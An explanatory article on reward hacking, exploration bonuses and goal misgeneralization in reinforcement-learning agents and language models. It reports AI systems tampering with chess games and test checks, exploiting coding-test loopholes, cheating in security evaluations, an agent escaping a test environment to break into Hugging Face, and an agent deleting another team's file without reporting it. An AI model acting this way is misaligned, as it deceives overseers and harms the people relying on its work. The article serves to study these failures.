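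For five of the nine faulty rewards, the true reward fell as the networks grew. In four of those five, it fell suddenly when the agent switched to a different kind of behaviour. This is probably because doing the task properly is the best way to earn the faulty reward until the agent becomes capable enough to find a way to earn more of it. Good results from weaker agents therefore don't guarantee good results from stronger ones. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect the bad policies automatically by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy, but each detector did little better than chance, or worse, on at least one of five tasks.

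In most cases the faulty reward and the true one were positively correlated, even in the situations that the trained agents reached, but this didn't help much either.

The other four rewards caused no such decline as networks grew. In Riverraid, larger networks that trained to survive without shooting also got better at the real game, although some agents found a bug that held their plane still at the start of the level. The results also depend on what the researchers chose as the true reward. In the diabetes task, larger networks reduced the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. This counted as a failure because the true reward was based on cost, though a patient who could afford the insulin might well consider it an improvement.

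All the agents used model-free algorithms, and a larger network does not necessarily understand its environment better. The study came closest to varying understanding in the epidemic task, where more testing gave the agent a more accurate picture of who was infected. With more testing, the agent earned about the same faulty reward and slightly less of the true one. The study is therefore good evidence that capability can make a faulty reward more harmful, but only weak evidence about world models.

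*You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) describes a later experiment in which the research group Palisade told language models to win at chess against Stockfish, an engine they could not beat. OpenAI's o1-preview tried to tamper with the game in 36% of 123 runs. Its successor, o3, did so in 88% of runs and never won normally. The increase is consistent with the earlier results, but the two models differ in more than capability, and the goal came from an instruction rather than a training reward. Seeing how a faulty reward affects a language model requires observing its training.

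### Learning what the tests accept

Coding suits training by reward because the reward can be calculated automatically. The model writes a program, and its reward is the share of tests the program passes. But a program can pass the tests without solving the problem, just as the boat could score without finishing.

Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, studied what a model learns before it begins to cheat in this way. They trained the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct on about 3,200 programming problems. The tests that set the reward were incomplete and had three deliberate loopholes that let a program pass without solving the problem. A second, complete set of tests, whose results were not used in training, measured real success. A program counted as a hack if it scored at least 80% on the incomplete tests and less than 10% on the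 complete ones.

At regular points in training, the researchers showed the model the same problems and solutions and asked whether each solution was correct, whether a limited set of tests would accept it, and how it might pass despite being wrong. Two other language models graded the answers from 0 to 5, and people who checked a sample agreed with the grades 92% of the time. The model developed these skills in that order, well before it began to cheat frequently.

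| Training step (approx.) | What the model had begun to do |
|---|---|
| 27 | Judge whether a solution is correct |
| 47 | Predict whether the tests will accept it |
| 103 | Explain how a wrong solution could pass |
| 124 | Show all three skills on 35% of the collected hacks |
| 164 | Submit hacks at least 25% of the time |

The share of programs that passed the complete tests rose to 49% near step 100 and then fell to 12%. The reward still rose steadily as the share passing the weak tests climbed to 86%. By the end, about 65% of the model's programs were hacks.

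The model's reasoning also defended hacks as correct solutions less often, falling from 82% of the time at step 40 to 14% by step 200. By then, it acknowledged in 74% of cases that the solution was wrong.

The combined score for the three skills helped predict later hacking. Versions of the model that hacked less than 5% of the time but had a high score were hacking 37% of the time twenty steps later. That was more than the 25% reached by versions with a low score that were already hacking 15% to 30% of the time.

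The second skill matters most to the argument about world models. A model that can predict whether the tests will accept a program has learned to predict the result of an action. That is a small world model of its own evaluator, and nobody built it in. There is some evidence that the model uses what it has learned. When Beigi and colleagues removed the internal patterns associated with all three skills, the hack rate fell by 26 percentage points, while coding accuracy in a separate test barely changed (from 61% to 59%). This shows that the three patterns together contribute to hacking, but not how much prediction contributes on its own. Removing them also didn't solve the problem, since more of the programs then failed the tests.

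The questions may exaggerate how much the model had worked out for itself, because they mentioned that a limited set of tests might exist and asked for a way past them. A good answer therefore shows that the model could find one when prompted, not that it was already looking. An honest programmer also needs some of these skills to judge whether code is correct and guess which cases a test has missed. The researchers had also planted the loopholes, which makes them easier to study than the ones real developers overlook.

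### Closing the loophole

The researchers also tested what happens when developers discover the problem. At about step 180, when the hack rate was 40%, they made several copies of the model and continued training each with a different reward.

The model kept cheating after two of the three loopholes were closed. Within 60 steps it had switched to the remaining one, which it used in 49% to 61% of its programs, depending on which loophole was left open. The penalty on the courtyard's flowerbed had the same weakness.

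Replacing the weak tests with the complete ones worked much better, cutting the hack rate from 40% to 6% in 20 steps and then to 3%. But the score for the three skills hardly changed, and when the researchers brought back the faulty reward after 80 steps, the model took only 22 steps to reach a 25% hack rate, compared with 164 the first time. The better reward had changed the model's behavior without removing its ability to cheat. This is unsurprising, because knowing what makes a program wrong also helps in writing correct ones.

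Model size mattered here, as it had for Pan and colleagues. After the same training, a model with 1.5 billion parameters hacked 8% of the time, one with 7 billion 48%, and one with 14 billion 65%. In this setting, a model had to be capable enough to understand the tests before it could cheat them. The increase from 48% to 65% is weaker evidence for the effect of size than the increase from 8% to 48%, because the 14-billion model had instruction tuning and the 7-billion model's figures match those given elsewhere in the study for a version without it.

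### Cheating outside the training environment

Models that people use also cheat, at least on tests of hacking skill. In 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating in its cybersecurity evaluations, which it defined as going outside the permitted scope or doing something the rules explicitly forbade. Nobody had asked the models to cheat. An automated monitor read their reasoning and actions, and the institute treats its counts as lower bounds because the monitor may miss cases. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that all five models cheated and that, when asked afterwards, they called it wrong less than half the time. Ignorance of the rules was not always the cause, since OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions and then carried them out, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by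 Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

Telling models not to cheat helps, though not reliably. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 security puzzles under three sets of instructions. The models cheated in 33% of attempts with no warning, and in 8.5% when the instructions listed forbidden behaviour and threatened automatic failure. Eight models still passed puzzles by cheating under the strictest instructions, and four cheated more with a warning than without one. The cheating also shifted from looking up answers towards probing the test system, as Beigi and colleagues' model had shifted between loopholes.

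The amount of cheating found depends heavily on the search method. Kouremetis notes that an earlier audit by the US standards agency NIST found cheating in only 0.3% of logs from the same benchmark. NIST used people to confirm each case but warned that its tool could miss others. The audit also used old logs collected for other purposes.

The consequences now extend beyond test scores. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that in July 2026 a group of OpenAI agents escaped from a controlled test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation.

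### How much models differ

In December 2026 the security start-up Gray Swan published a comparison of 20 models on more everyday work. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, adds that the scenarios cover 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant, and that cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. One agent that was told to free up space in a shared file store deleted a large file another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

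| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models with the lowest rates. InternetUA reports that open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot, which anyone can download, were among the worst.

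The gap between 0.8% and 1.1% could easily be chance, unlike the gap between 0.8% and 62.8%. The developers of all these models use reward training, so such training does not inevitably lead to frequent cheating. Google's models range from 8.0% to 62.8%, which suggests that much depends on how a company trains a particular model. The finding that more capable agents cheat more also does not always hold, since GPT-6.2 Astra is one of the most capable models in the world and has the lowest rate. Pan and colleagues, like Beigi and colleagues, made their agents more capable while leaving the reward faulty, but a company can improve both the agent and the reward.

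The table doesn't show why the best models did well. Their developers may have closed loopholes in the training tasks, penalised cheating when they caught it, or trained the models more generally to respect what users want. Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private, so the models are unlikely to have memorised them, but a model could still recognise that it is being tested and behave better than usual.

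A model that rarely cheats can also be good at cheating. Among the models of different sizes and types that Beigi and colleagues compared, an instruction-tuned Llama 3 scored highest on the three skills but hacked less than the other instruction-tuned models. Their 14-billion-parameter model quickly went back to cheating once the faulty reward returned. The same could happen when a company keeps training a well-behaved model on new tasks, some of which have loopholes nobody has noticed.

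An average can also hide a fault concentrated in one scenario. A model that cheated every time in one scenario and never in the other 24 would have a rate of 4%, close to that of the two Claude models. The fault would be serious and repeatable for anyone whose work resembled that scenario, but wouldn't affect anyone else. Even a rate of 0.8% would give a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100 tasks, if the rate carried over to ordinary work and each task were independent.

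How much that matters depends on what the cheating leads to. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, relays the view that such a model is a warning about higher-stakes settings. Beigi and colleagues found some support for this. As the skills that preceded hacking grew, the model's rate of harmful answers to questions unrelated to coding also grew, about 45 steps later. This is a correlation across versions of a model in training, and both quantities were rising anyway, but the delay makes a coincidence of timing less likely. The Decoder reports that the AI Security Institute has a different worry, which is that more capable models may cheat in ways that are harder to detect and do more damage, even if the rate of cheating stays the same.

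## When the agent is rewarded for exploring

An agent can only exploit a reward it has found, and in some tasks it hardly ever finds one. In those tasks, designers often also reward the agent for exploring. The extra reward can make a task learnable that otherwise wouldn't be, but it also gives the agent something to pursue that nobody wanted for its own sake.

### When points are too rare to learn from

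The standard example is Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player guides an explorer through a maze of rooms, jumping over rolling skulls. The first level has 24 rooms, and points come only from events such as picking up a key or opening a door. Reaching the first key takes about 70 decisions, according to *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, 2026). *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) reports that an agent pressing buttons at random gets the key once every few hundred thousand steps and leaves the first room once every few million.

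Until the agent earns its first points, everything it tries returns zero, so training has nothing to reinforce. According to OpenAI's *Reinforcement learning with prediction based rewards*, DQN, an early model-free agent that learned many Atari games, scored 0% of the human average only in Montezuma's Revenge.

### Two ways to pay for novelty

An intrinsic reward is a bonus for novelty or surprise, which the training program calculates from the agent's own experience. The agent then learns from the sum

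total reward = e + β · i

where e is the task reward, i is the intrinsic reward and β sets its weight. In a small environment, i can be 1/√n, where n is the number of visits to the current state. That gives 1 on the first visit and 0.1 on the hundredth. Counting works badly with video, because almost every image is new in some detail.

A world model offers another measure. The agent predicts what it will see next, and the bonus is the size of its error:

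i = ‖ f(xₜ, aₜ) − φ(xₜ₊₁) ‖²

Here xₜ is the image at step t and aₜ is the action. The function φ turns an image into a shorter list of numbers, its features, and f is the world model's prediction of the next features. The bars and the square mean the sum of the squared differences between the predicted and actual features. As the model learns about a place, its errors there shrink and so does the bonus. The bonus has the opposite effect to the penalties for model uncertainty that designers use against model exploitation, because it rewards the agent where its model is unreliable.

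Much depends on φ, which *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017) trains by having a network predict, from two consecutive images, which action the agent took between them. The features that help with this prediction mostly describe things the agent can affect, so φ tends to leave out irrelevant scenery.

Random network distillation (RND) doesn't predict the future at all. Its bonus is

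i = ‖ ĝ(xₜ₊₁) − g(xₜ₊₁) ‖²

where g is a network with random weights that never change. Its output for any image is meaningless but fixed. The second network, ĝ, learns to reproduce that output for the images the agent has seen. It does well on familiar images and badly on unfamiliar ones, so its error indicates novelty. Neither network receives the action, which means that RND involves no world model in the narrow sense, and designers can add it to a model-free agent. An agent can therefore have a strong drive to explore without any ability to plan.

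### The noisy television

Suppose a new room yields a surprise of 1 at the first step, then 1/2, 1/4 and so on. A nearby screen shows the result of a fresh coin toss at every step, 1 for heads and 0 for tails. The best prediction is 0.5, which is always wrong by 0.5, so the squared error stays at 0.25 however long the agent watches.

| Steps spent | Total bonus from the room | Total bonus from the screen |
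|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 1.875 | 1 |
| 8 | 1.992 | 2 |
| 100 | just under 2 | 25 |

The screen's total reward overtakes the room's at step 8. With a discount factor of 0.99, watching the screen forever has a return of 25, more than twelve times the room's return of 1.98. Even with an endless supply of new rooms, an agent that left each one at the best moment would get more reward per step than from the screen only if the walk to the next room took fewer than four steps.

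This is the noisy television problem. To test it, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, built a simulated maze of nine rooms, with a single reward of +1 in the room furthest from the start. Agents that learned from this reward alone never reached that room. Agents that also received a prediction-error bonus usually learned to reach it every time. The researchers then added a television and an action that changed the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically, although in long runs some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently.

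This effect can occur without a television or even real randomness. Burda and colleagues point out that a model will also keep making errors if it is too simple or can't see everything relevant. In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent given a bonus for prediction errors ended up moving back and forth between two rooms. The game sometimes repeated the agent's last action instead of carrying out the new one (a standard way to stop agents memorising a sequence of moves), so the agent couldn't reliably predict whether a step near the doorway would take it through. It kept earning the bonus from this uncertainty and averaged 400 points in the game.

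### How far later methods cure it

RND was the first widely used remedy, but a television with many different pictures can still trap an RND agent by continually showing it unfamiliar images. OpenAI had called RND "immune to the noisy-TV problem" on the grounds that g always gives the same output for the same image, so the error has no random part. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) gave agents an action that brought up random photographs, and it trapped both RND and the method that learns features by guessing actions. In *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025), an RND agent spent two to four times as long in a noisy room as an agent trained to reach a goal, though its success rate fell only slightly more (by 11% rather than 8%).

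A better idea, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 1991, is to reward the agent for learning instead of for error. *Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026) uses a second network to estimate the error that would remain after unlimited training, and subtracts it from the model's error. For the coin toss, the bonus becomes 0.25 − 0.25 = 0, while the new room still yields a total of 2. In a small grid world that mixed predictable and random transitions, this bonus produced a more accurate world model than RND did, and did so faster.

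In *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, Hou, An and Du (2025) reward the agent for how much its model has improved since the previous update. One of their tests used Mountain Car, a simple driving task, and measured how much of the range of positions and speeds each agent visited. In the noisy version, one of the agent's controls could replace its observation with random numbers.

| Bonus | Coverage without noise | Coverage with noise |
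|---|---|---|
| Learning progress | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| Disagreement among several models | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| RND | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| Prediction error in learned features | 90.9% | 12.8% |

Rewarding progress gave the best result with noise, but four of the six rival methods explored more when there was no noise. These figures come from only five runs per method, and the gap between the top two methods with noise is smaller than the variation between runs. *Temporal Representations for Exploration* (2026) reports another method that covered an entire grid world despite a noisy region. Researchers can now largely keep agents from getting stuck on noise in test environments, though this can reduce exploration when there is no noise, and Hou and colleagues still describe noise-robust exploration as an open problem.

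An exploration bonus that ignores randomness can still reward an agent for learning things irrelevant to its task. A bonus for learning, for example, would reward the agent for watching a long film on a television, because the film would give it plenty to learn.

### What curious agents did

The 2018 study with the maze also trained agents on the prediction-error bonus alone in 54 environments. Agents that used features learned by guessing actions still scored higher than random play in 75% of the Atari games. In a few games, the agents did worse than random play. An agent in Super Mario Bros. discovered 11 levels. Burda and colleagues suggest that the bonus works because people design games to keep showing players something new as they progress.

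Pong and Bowling were exceptions. In Pong, a table-tennis game, the agent tried to prolong the game against the computer player instead of winning. When one agent controlled both paddles, the rallies became so long that they broke the game's emulator. In Bowling, the agent played better than agents trained on the score. OpenAI attributes this to the scoreboard's hard-to-predict flashing after a strike. A supervisor looking only at the results would have wrongly concluded that the agent had learned to bowl for points.

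RND averaged 8,152 points on Montezuma's Revenge, compared with 4,753 for an average person and 2,497 for the same kind of agent without a bonus. The best agents often found 22 of the 24 rooms but rarely finished the level. The level has four keys and six doors. Any key opens any door but works only once, so the player has to save two keys for the last two doors instead of using them for quick points. The bonus for saving them was too small to outweigh those points.

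Burda and colleagues also noticed that once the agent had collected all the points it could reliably get, it jumped back and forth over a moving skull, slipped between laser gates, and stepped on and off disappearing bridges. They tentatively suggest that such moments are hard to reach and therefore rare in the agent's experience, which would keep the bonus high. They did not test this explanation, but it is plausible because the bonus also spiked when the agent narrowly escaped an enemy or lost a life.

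### Where exploration stands in 2026

The 2018 scores are now history, although progress depends heavily on what the agent is allowed to do.

| Agent on Montezuma's Revenge | Year | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction-error bonus | 2018 | 400 |
| RND | 2018 | 8,152 |
| Dreamer (third version) | 2023 | 1,829 |
| Wayfarer | 2026 | 4,187 |
| Search with saved games, then training | 2026 | 196,312 |

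Lintunen and Machado's agent, Wayfarer, plays a single copy of the game for 200 million frames. Most of the RND runs used 128 copies and about 2 billion frames, so a lower score from Wayfarer is still an advance. Wayfarer learns skills that last several steps, such as going right and down a ladder. Each skill is trained with an intrinsic reward for raising or lowering one slowly changing feature of the agent's situation. Changing that feature tends to move the agent into another part of the game. In Private Eye, a detective game, Wayfarer learned a skill for reaching a gun that takes about 600 correct decisions to find. But in Pitfall!, a jungle adventure, its average score is slightly below zero.

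*Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (Mhammedi and Cohan, 2026) describes a way to explore without training a policy. A program runs 128 copies of a game in four groups, and each copy mostly presses random buttons for a few steps at a time. Whenever a copy loses a life, the program replaces it with a clone of the highest-scoring survivor in its group, using the RND error to break ties. With survivors picked at random instead, the search couldn't finish the first level. A policy then learned from the best routes, using only the game's own rewards, and averaged 101,972 points in Pitfall!, where the human average is 6,464. The method requires a simulator that can save and restore any moment of play, and training the policy took at least 15 billion more frames.

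This search also found a previously undocumented loophole. If the explorer jumps from a rope onto a skull's platform while carrying a key, the key disappears and the score goes up. Another key later appears in the first room, so the trick can be repeated indefinitely. Mhammedi and Cohan had to count the trick as a death to keep the search from getting stuck on it. Better exploration is also better at finding flaws in the reward, which is useful if designers look for them before training the final policy.

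### Novelty bonuses for language models

Language models also receive little reward on problems they seldom solve, and developers have tried many bonuses to encourage exploration. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) lists 14 such attempts, one of which uses RND. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) argues that RND needs extra networks, which complicate training at the scale of language models. It instead measures novelty from the model's own internal representations.

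*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) warns of a version of the "noisy television" problem in which the language model generates the noise itself. With some novelty measures that take little compute, a model can raise its bonus by writing incoherent text. *Count Counts* (2025) similarly finds that giving a bonus too frequently encourages aimless exploration, and its method discards isolated spikes in the bonus.

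Other designs tie the bonus to the task. *CDE* (2025) caps it at the task reward divided by a constant, κ. If the reward for a correct answer is 1 and κ is 4, the bonus can add at most 0.25. *ExTra* (2026) rewards novelty only when the answer is correct, so the model gets no bonus for finding new ways to fail. This protects against gibberish, but it relies on the check for correctness. If the check has loopholes, like the coding tests that Beigi and colleagues used, a program that passes by an unfamiliar trick will get a higher reward than a familiar, legitimate solution.

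### A second objective

Designers want the agent to explore so that it learns the task, but the sum e + β · i rewards novelty whether or not it helps. Keeping β small seems an obvious precaution. Suppose a task gives 1 point every 20 steps, or 0.05 per step, and the coin-toss screen gives 0.25β per step. At β = 1, the screen gives five times as much reward as the task. At β = 0.01, the weight Burda and colleagues used in a few Atari games with rare rewards, the screen gives only 0.0025 per step, one-twentieth as much as the task.

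Before the agent has found the task reward, however, the bonus is its only reward, so it favors the screen at any positive β. A small weight therefore gives no protection when the agent most needs to explore. This fits the maze result, in which the television delayed agents but some eventually settled on the goal. The same reasoning applies after the agent has collected every point it can get. Even a small bonus can then determine what it does next, and the RND agent began to play with skulls at that stage.

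### Learning about danger by meeting it

An agent that learns only from its own experience can't know that skulls are deadly until it has touched one or come close. The bonus rewards it for trying, and some designers deliberately remove the penalty for dying. In both 2018 studies, the researchers kept counting the intrinsic return after the game ended. The RND researchers found that this made agents explore more. The maze study's researchers did it because an end-of-game signal can reveal what the task rewards. Burda and colleagues wrote that death became "just another transition", which the agent would avoid only if what followed was boring.

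Dying usually earned the agents little bonus because it sent them back to a familiar starting point, so they learned to stay alive. But this caution was a by-product of how the games restart, and the same bonus would have rewarded dying if each death had led to a new room.

An agent may not have to learn about every danger separately. Lintunen and Machado took skills from Wayfarer when it had seen only the first room of Montezuma's Revenge and tested them elsewhere in the game. The skills still avoided skulls. This is encouraging for dangers that resemble ones the agent has already met, but the agent still needs a first encounter to learn from.

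### Fading bonuses, simulation and constraints

Bonuses for error or for rarely visited states shrink as the agent learns, at least without a noisy television, but they can still affect behaviour late in training, which is when the agent played with skulls. RND also divides the bonus by a running estimate of how much it varies. This keeps the bonus's scale consistent and can partly offset the shrinking.

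Designers can avoid the problem more reliably by never training the final policy on the bonus. Both 2026 methods do this. Wayfarer trains its skills on intrinsic rewards, while the network that chooses among skills and single moves learns from the game score. Mhammedi and Cohan use novelty only to direct the search. Their results show that an agent can benefit from extensive exploration without being rewarded for it afterwards, although it can still exploit any loophole in the task reward.

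The method also confines the dangerous part to a simulator, where losing a life does no real harm. It works beyond games too. Policies for a simulated robot hand learned to open a door, use a hammer and move a ball to a target, succeeding in 95% to 100% of trials. But a simulator contains only the dangers its designers included. Practice inside a learned world model has a similar limit, because the model can't reliably predict a danger until it has learned about that danger from data.

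Some agents have to keep learning after they leave the simulator. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) observes that when an agent is unsure how its environment works, every action is partly an experiment and may end in catastrophe. Methods for safe exploration usually have the agent learn a model that estimates its own uncertainty, then forbid actions whose risk, estimated pessimistically, exceeds a safety limit. Suppose the courtyard robot has three models, which put the chance of letting the sheep out through the gate at 0%, 2% and 8%, and the limit is 5%. The average, 3.3%, would allow the robot to push the gate, but the method uses the highest estimate and forbids it. The robot has to gather evidence more safely first, perhaps by watching the gardener.

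Many of these methods also reward the agent for seeking uncertainty, so the same gate attracts the robot and is off limits to it. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* proposes that the agent explore only when it would not learn enough by following the policy that currently looks best, and aims to keep it within the limits throughout. That protection depends on the uncertainty estimates, so a model as overconfident as the small one that Amigo and colleagues measured could classify a dangerous action as safe. The limits also cover only the harms that designers have specified.

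## What the agent ends up pursuing

Designers can't tell from the formula for an exploration bonus what goal an agent will have after training on it. In *My AGI Threat Model*, Byrnes worries that a reward for curiosity, which engineers add only to help an agent learn, could leave it with a lasting drive to invent and solve ever harder mathematics problems. He thinks such effects are very hard to predict because rewards shape an agent's goals only indirectly.

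### How a planner gets its goals

Byrnes describes an agent with three learned parts: a world model, a value function, and a planner that proposes plans for the value function to rate. Separate, human-written code calculates the reward that adjusts the value function. Byrnes expects all three parts to keep learning after release. For example, if the agent picks up a new idea in a conversation, it can't use it well until the value function has rated it.

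The reward code and the value function work on different inputs. The code might check only whether somebody is pressing a button or whether the answer to a sum is correct. The value function rates concepts in the world model, and these can be as abstract as "the universe is infinite" or "surgery on my own reward circuits", which the code can't score. Conversely, a sight or sound the agent has never conceived of may trigger a reward, but the agent can't plan to bring it about.

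Training therefore has to turn rewards into ratings of concepts. In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, Byrnes imagines a simple updating rule that contains no knowledge of the world. When a reward is higher or lower than the agent predicted, the rule adjusts the ratings of whatever concepts were active at the time.

Suppose the warehouse robot predicts its reward by adding up the ratings of the active concepts. Early in training, "parcel at the loading dock" gets a rating of 10. Later the robot learns to read labels, and "parcel at the address on its label" becomes active at the same moments, because every parcel in training is addressed to the dock. But the dock concept already predicts the full reward of 10, so there is no error left to correct and the address concept stays at zero. Byrnes calls this "finders keepers", and psychologists call a similar effect in animals "blocking".

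Byrnes gives several other reasons why learned values may not match the reward:

- **Ambiguous evidence.** An agent that loses reward when its lies come to light may learn to avoid lying or to avoid getting caught. Its record of rewards fits both.
- **Faulty credit.** The updating rule may pick the wrong cause. The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett once felt butterflies on a date, took them for love and turned out to have the flu.
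- **Conflicting parts.** Someone who likes sweets but wants to stay healthy may throw out all the sweets at a moment when they aren't hungry. In the same way, a reward meant to balance several aims could produce an agent in which one aim shuts out the rest.
- **Changing concepts.** An agent that aims to do what its programmer wants may start by modelling the programmer as having one consistent set of wishes. If it later learns that people's wishes conflict and vary with the situation, the old goal no longer picks out a definite course of action. Byrnes warns that this could happen after years of good behaviour.

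### Demski's objection

Byrnes originally described the problem as a mismatch between the value function and the reward function. Abram Demski, another AI safety researcher, objected in the comments that nobody wants the two to be equal, because values also include future rewards.

Suppose an agent's reward at each step is its height in metres, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. At the top of a 10-metre slide, it receives 10 once and then stays on the ground forever, so the value of being there is 10. On a three-metre platform where it can stay, it receives only 3 per step, but the value is 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30. An agent that compared the two places by immediate reward would choose the slide, despite its lower value.

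Byrnes conceded the point and now claims that learned values may differ from the expected *sum* of rewards. He had been thinking of a planner that imagines a whole outing, from putting on its shoes to eating sweets from the shop, and judges the plan by the sweets at the end, which is close to predicting reward. Once the outing becomes a habit, putting on the shoes seems worthwhile without any thought of sweets, and this is value in Demski's sense.

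Demski suggested that a good value function's predictions should never be catastrophically wrong. This is a stricter requirement than being right on average, because the average covers only situations the agent has met. He also doubted that future agents would keep learning after release, since developers increasingly do most of the training beforehand. If he is right, an agent's values would be less likely to drift in use, but new rewards couldn't correct them.

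### Running past the coin

Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent competently pursues the wrong goal in new situations even though its training reward was correct. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations. The best known uses CoinRun, a simple platform game in which the agent starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin.

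The researchers trained an agent with PPO for 200 million steps on 100,000 randomly generated levels. Every level had the coin at the right-hand end, next to a wall. They then moved the coin to a random reachable place. The agent still jumped over obstacles and avoided enemies, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

An agent that runs right will often hit the coin by accident, so its success rate means little without a comparison. In *CoinRun* (2023), Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues repeated the experiment and tested their agent on 50,000 new levels. It got the coin in 59.13% of them, while a policy that moved or jumped to the right at random got it in 55.50%. The trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava could easily explain the difference. In one level, the trained agent jumped up and down against the right-hand wall while the coin was in plain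 view behind it.

Langosco and colleagues instead compared their trained agent with an agent that cannot see the coin. The trained agent missed the coin less often, so it may not have been completely indifferent to it.

To distinguish a wrong goal from incompetence, researchers have compared two explanations of an agent's path: that the agent is heading for a goal, or that it is following fixed reactions to whatever is in front of it. In a small grid world, the first explanation had a probability of over 99.9% for a path that led efficiently to the wrong square, and about 7% for aimless wandering. The researchers generated these paths themselves, and they say the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

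### A little variety goes a long way, sometimes

When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels, the agent became much better at going for it, even though the incentive to change was tiny. If an agent that ignores the coin still hits about 55% of the displaced ones, as the crude policy did, it loses 45% of the reward in 2% of levels, or 0.9% overall. When the coin is always at the end, ignoring it loses no reward, so no amount of extra training would have created an incentive to go for it.

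An agent can learn to collect coins anywhere in a level even if they don't appear throughout the level during training. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent did this after training with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of each level.

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a piece of cheese in a maze. The cheese was always in the top right corner, and the agent learned to go to the corner. They then varied the cheese's position within larger and larger regions around that corner. The agent improved, but it kept relying on location until the region was quite large. A designer therefore can't assume that a little variety will be enough, and also has to know which feature to vary.

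### Two wrong goals in one agent

PPO trains a policy and a value function together, but only the policy chooses the actions. Langosco and colleagues checked what each part of the CoinRun agent had learned. Over 950 images, the value function gave much higher ratings near the end of a level, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. So the value function had learned to rate the wrong thing highly, much as one would expect from Byrnes's account.

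The policy had learned something different from the value function. The researchers changed the end wall so that the agent could walk through it. The value function gave its highest rating just to the left of the wall, where the coin used to be. If the policy had been aiming for that spot, the agent would have stopped there, but it kept moving right and passed through the wall all 114 times it reached it.

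A planner that used this value function to choose its moves would probably have stopped at the wall. Training on the same levels with the same correct reward had produced two different wrong goals, and the agent's design determined which one showed in its behaviour. PPO is a model-free method, so the CoinRun result is indirect evidence about model-based agents.

Another of their experiments shows how an agent can come to pursue a means as an end. In a maze game, the agent earned a point for each chest it opened, and each chest used up a key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so picking up every key made sense. The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests, but the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed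 how many keys it had.

Byrnes worries that something similar could happen in far more capable agents. If a programmer wants to stop climate change, an agent that aims to do what the programmer wants will work on that too. Faulty credit assignment could make stopping climate change a goal in itself, which the agent would keep pursuing after the programmer told it to stop. The maze result shows that training can produce this kind of confusion, although the agent there only wasted a little time collecting spare keys.

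### Predicting goals from the training history

An agent's goals would be less surprising if designers could predict them from its training. Brown and Young's *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is the most systematic attempt at this so far. They used PPO to train agents to find an object of a certain colour and shape, such as a red cross, in small mazes. Some agents then had a second stage of training with a different target. For their first analysis, they trained 108 agents and tested each one in mazes containing two objects, using all 276 pairings of 24 objects. These agents had only seen one object at a time before, so their training didn't determine which of the two they should choose.

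Their choices were nevertheless consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and assumed that

chance of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

If A scores one point more than B and two more than C, the agent should choose A over B 73% of the time and A over C 88% of the time. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the object chosen more often in 90% of the remaining pairs. The agents had acquired something like stable preferences over objects they had never had to compare.

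Shape usually influenced these preferences more than colour. Langosco and colleagues had found the opposite in a similar test. After training on yellow lines, their agent chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. Both teams used PPO and image-processing networks, so finer details must explain the difference, and there is no simple rule for which feature an agent will pursue.

An agent that had first learned to find one object still favoured that object's features after a second stage of training that didn't reward them. When the two targets shared a feature, the agent came to value that feature more strongly and put much less value on whatever was new about the second target. "Finders keepers" predicts this, though here the effect appeared in the behaviour of model-free agents and not in a planner's value function. Training on the same two targets in the reverse order could therefore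 produce an agent with quite different preferences.

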